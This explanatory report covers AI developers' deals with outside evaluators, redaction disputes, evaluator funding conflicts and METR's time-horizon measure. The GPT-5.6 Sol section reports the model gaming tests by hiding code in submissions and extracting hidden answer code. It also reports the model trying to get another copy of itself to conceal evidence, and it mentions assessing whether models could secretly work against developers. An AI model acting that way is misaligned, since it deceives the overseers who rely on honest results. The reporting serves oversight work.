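Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in an essay on 12 September 2026 that called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and he named METR as a suitable candidate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that day that his company would do the same, and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

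Anthropic said embedded evaluators would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but the two companies had not yet agreed what Faculty could see or how it would report.

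Anthropic and OpenAI were privately asking for more control than their public statements suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of the two people said that by 8 October, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed.

Both companies disputed this account, at least in part. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It told Reuters that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

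OpenAI's description does not fit two of its agreements from that summer. OpenAI had required approval of METR's whole post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the terms of the monitoring pilot prevented the evaluators from independently disclosing redactions. Both agreements came before the September pledges, so OpenAI may have been describing a new policy, though it called the policy standard practice.

Evaluators had meanwhile published their own minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in September calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic announced METR's new access the next day. The timing suggests that public pressure helped,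 though the talks had already begun to progress.

Anthropic's announcement described three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio started here, with a review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.
- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge.
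- The top tier adds access similar to an employee's, with much the same publication rights. METR was the only evaluator in it.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, said that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. It also said that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison fits the inspectors' daily presence but not their authority. METR is in Anthropic's offices because Anthropic invited it, while bank inspectors work for a regulator with legal powers and the bank cannot choose or remove them.

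OpenAI followed with four agreements on 16 November. It promised evaluators some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months assessing whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a research nonprofit, will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish some of what it learns.

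Under Apollo's publication terms, OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It can publish information learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may tell readers so. The attestation requirement protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstanding, but it also lets the company keep an employee's truthful account out of the report if Apollo cannot establish it independently.

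The other agreements are narrower. Transluce cannot publicly share its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's first assessment was narrower than METR had proposed. A planned second assessment, on monitoring, still depended on agreement about its scope.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short pilots, the evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal messaging, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalled seeing evaluators haggle over small improvements in access. He said that when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, nobody had a good answer.

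Balesni was one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. According to thezvi, the stated reason involved improper sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. Thezvi argued that the dismissals, justified or not, may discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators. An embedded evaluator with few willing sources loses much of the advantage of working inside the company.

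OpenAI called these agreements a first phase and said longer engagements would follow. It presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the September White House accord, which asks for independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work. That may be correct, but Altman had promised more than the accord requires. By late November, one evaluator at one developer had something close to an employee's access. METR's *Updates* (2026), its list of publications, had no entry up to 5 November that METR described as the embedded team's work, though three weeks would have been very little time to produce one. The right to publish unwelcome findings had therefore not yet been tested in public.

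### The fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals

Developers told evaluators that people working inside their companies could take proprietary information to competitors. The Indian Express reported two measures under discussion: having the developer's staff observe embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Even an honest evaluator could pass on a developer's secrets. A researcher who has seen which training methods worked at one company will remember them at the next, and may steer a conversation there without meaning to. Company laptops and escorts make it harder to copy files, but they can't prevent this. Developers already run the same risk with their own employees, who often leave for competitors, though an evaluator may work with several competitors at once. The Indian Express gave no example of an evaluator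 passing on a secret.

Each measure would also make the evaluations less useful. An employee is unlikely to criticise a manager's safety decisions while another employee takes notes, which is presumably why METR asked for private interviews. A ban on working at two developers would be especially harmful if it applied to whole organisations, because few groups have the necessary skills and those that work with several companies can notice problems they share. METR signed with OpenAI a month after its team started at Anthropic, so the companies evidently did not impose such a ban on METR as a whole. A separate team for each developer would be a sensible compromise if the organisation also kept the teams' notes apart.

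### The redaction argument of November 2026

The dispute over METR's 11-week review concerned the removal of most of METR's best evidence from a full report of about 100 pages. METR complained that the public "must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". The review's main conclusion, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, was not part of the dispute.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that the report was not transparent about its evidence. The cuts also kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates of the acceleration. By thezvi's account, Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

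In a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing the details would worsen the risks that worried METR if it helped other developers go faster. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the pros and cons. He also promised a separate report with the company's own analysis.

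His argument is strong for some of the evidence. METR was trying to establish why Anthropic's models were improving faster, and a convincing answer would have to identify the changes that worked. A competitor could then try those changes. Better drafting could not have removed this problem entirely, because answering METR's question required evidence that would also help competitors.

The argument is less convincing as a defence of every redaction. METR also had data on headcount, lines of code and staff surveys, which seem much less useful to a rival than a record of which training methods saved the most computing power. Anthropic may have redacted little of that data. Outsiders can't tell whether its redactions were justified, because it also redacted METR's detailed description of the data.

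Anthropic also had a commercial motive, which McCandlish acknowledged, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Commercial interest and safety both favoured keeping the same pages secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. Mixed motives do not make the published conclusions false, and there is little sign that Anthropic used the redactions to suppress a finding it disliked. METR was free to publish its overall view of the risk, and that view was awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

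METR said that much of the redacted evidence was open to several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. The redacted evidence may therefore include more uncertainty as well as more support for METR's case. thezvi thought METR was implying that it had a stronger case than it was allowed to make, which may also be right.

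### Reading a redacted finding

A redacted finding is best treated as expert testimony. Readers of the November report know who the evaluators were, roughly what they saw and that Anthropic could not overrule their conclusion. But readers cannot tell how strongly the hidden evidence supports that conclusion, or whether another competent team would interpret it the same way. They also cannot tell from a redaction alone whether the missing material was favourable to the developer.

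A report's terms determine what readers can infer when it mentions no redactions. In the November review, METR stated that it had covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, either in its table or elsewhere in the text, so a reader who trusts METR can assume that nothing else important is missing. In the four-company report, the absence of a note means only that METR did not consider any redaction highly relevant. Readers can infer nothing from the absence of a note in the public summary of the OpenAI pilot, because the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions.

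A report can also depend on non-public evidence without containing any redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concerned Anthropic's February risk report. For this review, Anthropic gave METR a non-public document that included an internal review and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR also used a version of the risk report with five passages that were not in the public version.

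Evidence that the evaluator never saw leaves a more serious gap than redacted evidence. In a small number of cases during the 11-week review, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. METR weighed the redacted evidence before reaching its conclusions, but it could not weigh what Anthropic had withheld, and freer publication terms would not have changed that.

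A second reviewer with clearance to read the full text could narrow the gap between what the evaluator knows and what the public can check. METR (2026) played a similar role when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. It read the original version and assessed the company's redactions, including their scope and whether the publicly stated reasons for them were sound. In November, METR wrote the redacted report itself, so readers had no comparable outside opinion on the redactions.

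The second reviewer could check whether each cut fitted Anthropic's stated reason, but it would be more useful for them to interpret the evidence independently. METR and Anthropic were both unsure how to interpret it, so the conclusion would be more credible if the second reviewer reached it separately. If the second reviewer disagreed, readers would learn how much the conclusion had depended on METR's judgement. Giving a few more people access would increase the risk of a leak only slightly, since many people at Anthropic and METR have already seen the material.

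The reviewer would need to be independent of both METR and Anthropic, but would still be working from data that Anthropic had selected. If Anthropic also chose the reviewer, sceptics would have another reason for doubt. To get round the need for consent, thezvi endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and argued that legislators should see the full report. Congress could demand the withheld material as well as the redacted pages, but it would need technical experts to interpret them and a way to keep them secret. The public would still have to trust someone's judgement, though not only METR's.

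## Who pays for evaluations and how money affects independence

An evaluator has to pay for computing power to run its tests and for researchers, whom developers also want to hire. The money can come from developers, donors or governments, and developers often supply the computing power for free. Each source of support gives the evaluator a reason not to offend whoever provides it, which is a conflict of interest even if it never changes a finding.

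### Fees from developers

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that makes benchmarks, takes fees as well as donations. Its *Funders* page lists engagements with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic since 2024, including model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI. Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, and uses the profits mainly to subsidise its public research. That research therefore partly depends on repeat business from companies whose models Epoch compares.

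Before accepting such work, Epoch considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that gains would give it more to spend when its work matters most. The shares are part of a diversified portfolio, so they tie Epoch's finances more to the industry than to any single developer.

A paying client can also set conditions, and Epoch accepted one from OpenAI that it came to regret.

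### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch announced its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed problems, and Epoch offered $300 to $1,000 per problem. The mathematicians signed non-disclosure agreements, and to prevent leaks, Epoch told them not to discuss the problems by email or write them up in shared online editors. Most of them believed only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

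OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems in Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark, owned them and could see most of the solutions. On 20 December 2024 it announced its o3 model, with a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch updated its paper that day to thank OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", but did not mention money or access to the problems. In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, set out what the contributors had not known.

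Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised in a reply to the post. He wrote that, until around the launch of o3, the contract had barred Epoch from revealing that OpenAI was paying or that it had access to the data. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder. It had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was funding the work, and had never named the company.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* put more of the blame on Epoch. The agreement required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before naming it publicly. Epoch asked for permission ahead of the November announcement but received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. OpenAI was therefore partly responsible for the public silence, but Epoch could have told every contributor that an AI company was the sponsor, because nothing in the agreement prevented it.

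The dispute also raised doubts about the score. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Commenters urged Epoch to get this in writing, though one contributor pointed out that outsiders would struggle to check even a written promise. Others noted that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems, by running each experimental version of a model on them and keeping the changes that raised the score, which its competitors could not do. OpenAI denied that it had used FrontierMath to train o3 or to guide its development.

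Epoch's main safeguard was a held-out set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Besiroglu's reply suggested that this set already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch was still developing it and had not yet verified the 25% score. He personally believed the score was legitimate. Epoch settled on 50 problems and would give OpenAI only the questions. This would stop a model from learning Epoch's answers, but OpenAI could still study the questions or pay mathematicians to solve them. SecureBio, by contrast, keeps whole tasks private.

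The affair proved a conflict of interest and a failure to inform contributors, but not that OpenAI's money changed o3's score. Nobody in the LessWrong discussion produced evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems, and OpenAI had run the test itself, so there was no Epoch result for the money to influence. OpenAI did benefit, because it could announce a score on a test that most readers thought it had never seen.

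Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. It now names donors of $70,000 or more and most clients who pay at least $30,000. OpenAI remained a client. It commissioned a harder set of problems, and Epoch's list of work with OpenAI for 2026 includes an audit of FrontierMath's data. Epoch doesn't disclose how much clients pay, so readers can't tell how much income it would lose if OpenAI left.

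### METR's donors

METR avoids this problem by accepting no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, and it says it has never taken funding from AI companies. It relies mainly on donations, which have grown quickly. In October 2024 it was due to receive about $17 million from a group of donors, according to *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). A year later it was seeking around $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in commitments over six months, though these may cover several years of work.

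Donations have not solved METR's hiring problem. METR told donors in its *Progress Report* (2026) that their support had helped it recruit researchers and an experienced chief operating officer. But Beth Barnes, who leads METR, said it was still struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Barnes has also written that METR competes directly with developers for staff and that rapidly rising pay at AI companies makes this harder.

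METR names many of its supporters, including the Packard Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Sijbrandij Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR once accepted donations from developers' employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

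Several of the other donors, including Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, have close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money and has long worried about AI. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has personal ties to the same circle through her husband, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* describes these ties but says they do not mean the Amodei family is funding METR.

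Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the whole structure is compromised, because billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asks whether anyone would trust a similar arrangement in the oil or tobacco industry. The test in METR's own conflict policy is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less if they knew every conflict among the staff who worked on it. Bak-Coleman thinks the same test should apply to donors.

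In a post on X that spread in September 2026, the Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed that METR ultimately depended on Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had invested in Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported that the post had drawn nearly 5 million views but did not check whether its claim was true. Protos cited Forbes as reporting that Moskovitz and his wife had moved a stake of up to 0.8% of Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle, and that the stake could be worth more than $7 billion at the company's May valuation. Bass argued that this wealth reached METR through the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and through Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the foundation and brought him no personal benefit.

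METR's public list of supporters doesn't confirm the funding link in Bass's account, because it names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. But the list is incomplete, some donors on it pool money from many people, and METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) notes that its confidentiality rules cover funding, so outsiders can't rule the link out. The link is much better documented for Epoch, whose published list shows about $48 million from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, far more than from any other donor. When a Coefficient Giving employee has a conflict of interest, the organization can require an independent reviewer or remove the employee from the decision. These rules cover its employees' interests but not the investments of the people whose money it distributes.

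Even if Bass were right about the money, he would have shown only that a donor had an interest in good news about Anthropic, not that the donor had influenced a review. METR's published work on Anthropic offers little evidence of such influence, since METR rejected the company's argument about automated research and reported new vulnerabilities in the company's monitoring.

Bak-Coleman's point about careers is better documented. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports, with a link to METR's own disclosures, that one evaluator on the review of Anthropic that METR published in November 2026 was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time. METR was still able to answer "No" on a checklist that evaluators drew up for themselves, because the checklist covers only whether staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor. The journal PNAS, by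 comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. For an individual researcher, a possible job at a developer could easily matter more than who donates to their employer. There is no evidence that the job discussion affected the review.

In November, OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of four embedded evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over the company.

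### Access as a form of payment

METR refuses fees, but it has accepted model access and free tokens (the units of text by which developers charge for use) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. According to Barnes, several companies provide free access even when METR is not evaluating anything for them. The thief who stole METR's key used about $600,000 worth of donated credits, which gives some idea of the value of these donations.

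METR could probably use donations to buy the tokens it now gets free for models already on sale, but only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model. Of the 22 risk assessments METR lists, 19 were done in partnership with companies. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download.

A developer that dislikes a report can punish the evaluator by not inviting it back, without breaking a contract or withdrawing money. This risk exists even if the developer never makes a threat. It is greatest for evaluators that specialize in unreleased models, because their staff and reputation depend on access to the next one.

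The best evidence that this pressure has changed what an evaluator published is METR's own admissions about how it drafted its four-company report and the report on the Hugging Face attack. In both cases the pressure affected the wording and what METR chose to include, but METR stood by its conclusions. No comparable evidence has emerged that METR's donors altered a report.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR nearly meets the financial condition, apart from the free tokens. The operational condition is almost impossible for an evaluator of unreleased models to meet while developers decide who gets access.

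### A pooled fund

Government funding would free evaluators from developers' money, but it makes them depend on politicians instead, as the American testing centre does. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, proposed that the industry should pay without choosing who does the work. Their AI Assessment Fund would operate as follows:

1. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the first members together and provide the initial money.
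2. Each leading developer would then contribute a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie suggest 0.05%, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 levels. Philanthropists could add to this.
3. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum requirements for assessors, such as a record of testing models and good security, and approve methods.
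4. The fund would select an assessor for each job and pay it directly.
5. Assessors would move to a different developer after a set period. They would also have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

The proposal would remove the most direct financial pressure on a commercial evaluator, the link between a favourable report and the next fee. It would also help small evaluators that can't attract donations on METR's scale.

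But contributions would be voluntary unless a government required them, and a developer unhappy with its assessments could stop paying. The formula may also collect too little from a developer that rents computing power from a cloud company, because that developer has little capital spending of its own. Since a single fund would choose assessors across the industry, an evaluator that fell out with the fund's managers could lose most of its work at once, and industry would have a say in how those managers ran the fund. Rotation would be difficult too, since evaluators already struggle to find qualified staff and a new team would need time to learn a developer's systems.

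Koivula and Tlaie draw their main warning from financial auditing, where the company being audited also pays the auditor. In the early 2000s the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. They also cite research showing that such incentives systematically bias audit findings in management's favour. This is stronger evidence that money changes results than any yet available for AI evaluations, although Andersen stood to lose its consulting fees as well as its audit fee.

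Companies still pay their own auditors, but under rules that include the compulsory rotation of auditors for companies listed in the United Kingdom. A listed company also can't avoid an audit by refusing to open its books, whereas most AI developers can still turn an evaluator away. Koivula and Tlaie say that assessors must have sufficient access and suggest technical ways to protect a developer's secrets. Their proposed fund would choose and pay the assessor, but it would have no power to make a developer cooperate, so the developer would still decide which model the assessor saw and for how long.

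## How the time horizon is calculated and why it is disputed

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time. Ordinary benchmark scores are hard to compare over many years, because early models fail nearly every question on a hard test and later models pass nearly every question on an easy one. Human working time puts early and later models on the same scale. Critics object to how METR converts test runs into a number of hours, and METR itself disputes much of what other people conclude from that number.

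### From human working times to a curve

METR first works out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. If nobody attempted a task, or nobody succeeded, a METR researcher usually estimates its length.

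Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks. Sixty-six take a person seconds, 157 take between about a minute and 30 hours, and five are AI research problems that take at least eight hours.

METR then runs the model on every task, typically six to eight times, and marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff choose a harness beforehand using a small set of practice tasks, and several people later review any run that looks like cheating. The process takes at least one to two weeks, which is often all the time METR has before a release.

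The last step is to fit a curve that links success to task length. METR (2026) set out the formula in March. With base-2 logarithms, it is:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the model's predicted chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. For each model, METR finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

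For example, METR estimated in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so β × log₂(289/27) must equal the natural logarithm of 4. That gives 3.42β = 1.39, so β is about 0.41, which means each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

| Task length for a skilled person | Predicted chance of success |
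|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 30 hours | 26% |

These percentages illustrate the formula and are not measured success rates, and METR has since changed both the tasks and how it fits the curve. But they show how slowly predicted success can fall as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of nearly five hours would complete four in five tasks that take a person 27 minutes, and more than two in five that take a full working day.

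METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and calculates the doubling time from the slope. Since 2019, the horizon has doubled every six to seven months on average, but among more recent models it has doubled about every four months.

### One model, three time horizons

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had to approve before publication, shows how much a result can depend on a single scoring rule. With METR's usual harness, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would have to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

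| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If time horizons double every four months, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about a year and a half of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that, on the lowest figure, the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, and behind Claude Mythos. On the highest figure, it could do work that would take a person nearly seven weeks full-time.

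METR had good reason not to treat any of the three figures as robust. The standard rule works only if reviewers catch the cheating, and it counts a task as beyond the model even though the model might have solved it honestly without the shortcut. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit of the resulting interval exceeds five years of full-time work. Counting the attempts as successes produces a figure far outside the range METR's tasks can measure and credits the model with days of work it avoided doing.

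METR believes that the instructions in its harness and the exact wording of a task can both affect how often a model cheats. Stricter instructions might have brought the three figures closer together, though METR did not report trying them.

METR found the cheating somewhat reassuring because the model misbehaved openly, and because OpenAI had found and shared incidents from its internal use, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR reasoned that a company able to catch these incidents would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. That inference is weaker for a model that hides its misbehaviour well, and METR wrote that it might worry more if future models appeared much better behaved.

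### Too few long tasks

Even without cheating, METR's estimates for the best models are very imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the original study's main authors wrote in a list of its limitations, published by METR (2026) in January, that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

The intervals are wide because METR has too few tasks that the best models fail. To estimate a model's time horizon, it needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually doesn't. Later that month, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the larger set, and the interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

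David Rein of METR wrote of its time-horizon estimates, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Joel Becker, also of METR, told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the Opus 4.6 estimate from about 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20. Since May, METR's chart has carried a warning that figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

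Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays testers at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and three would cost at least $24,000. Few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for the month an attempt would take.

### The March correction and the shape of the curve

In March 2026 METR announced that it had been fitting the curve incorrectly. Its software included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve a little too shallow. The curves for the strongest models therefore crossed the 50% line too late, so their horizons were too long. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier language models. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, which Becker had given as about 14.5 hours, is now just under 12.

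The mistake was small compared with the confidence intervals, but it prompted METR to test its other assumptions, some of which mattered more.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | Often a factor of two either way | Included in the published intervals |
| Shape of the curve | Down by up to 35% for recent models | Up by as much as 100% |
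| Leaving out public tasks | Usually small; down 40% for Opus 4.6 | Larger changes, mostly down for recent models |
| Errors in human times | Down by perhaps 30%; anything from 0% to 60% is possible | Up by perhaps 20%; anything from 0% to 50% is possible |

The standard curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. It predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a task that takes a person a few seconds, but real models occasionally do. Fitting those failures flattens the whole curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon. METR demonstrated this by altering the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

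Most of the reasonable alternative curves METR tried would lower the 50% horizons of recent models, though generally not below the published intervals. Considering only the choice of curve, the headline figures for the best models are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

A second assumption is that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for models by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this by estimating the relationship from METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took humans longer were barely harder for the models. Outside that range, the usual assumption held fairly well. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. METR's estimates rose from about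 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, so much of that apparent progress fell in the range where longer tasks were barely harder.

### The people behind the human times

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's human testers were too few and too unusual to support the chart. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks, and most had attended leading universities. For the 97 tasks that make up most of the original study, METR had 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. Witkin considers it unscientific to generalise from three people to all software engineers.

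He also objects that paying testers $50 to $100 an hour rewarded them for working slowly. METR offset this with bonuses. Anyone who succeeded received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time for the task, and the fastest received the full rate multiplied by that average. On a task that takes four hours on average, a tester on $100 an hour would earn another $100 by taking an extra hour but could lose a $400 bonus. The incentive to work slowly would be strongest for testers who had no chance of being the fastest.

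The choice of testers could bias the models' time horizons in either direction. Testers more skilled than the average engineer would finish sooner, making the horizons look shorter. Testers new to a project would take longer than its own staff, making the horizons look longer. METR accepts the second point and advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer.

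The small number of testers per task is a weakness. METR found that four in five individual attempts fell within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, and that four in five of its researchers' estimates fell within a factor of four. A recorded time of 40 minutes or six hours would not be unusual for a task whose true length is two hours.

These errors distort individual horizons much more than the trend. If every human time were twice as long, every model's horizon would double, and the line on METR's chart would move up without becoming steeper. METR's tasks range from about a second to 30 hours, so even large random errors in their lengths have little effect on the slope.

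*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on 29 November 2026, supports this. It carried the uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The confidence intervals around the horizons became 14% wider, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of four months, that factor equals about five months of progress. ErnestScribbler is a pseudonymous writer who used AI for nearly all the code but has published it for others to check.

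METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length, reasoning that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. ErnestScribbler found that including them would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, because giving up after six hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. METR's March analysis had suggested that correcting for noise would lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%. Both corrections are plausible and they are similar in size, but they have opposite effects, so it is unclear whether errors in the human times have made the published horizons too long or too short.

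An error that grows with task length could still distort the trend. Humans have not successfully completed most of METR's longer tasks, so the times for those tasks are estimates. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that if the estimates are consistently too high or consistently too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler also suggested that METR may have assigned its strongest testers to its hardest tasks. Recorded times for hard tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy ones, and the chart would understate recent growth. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

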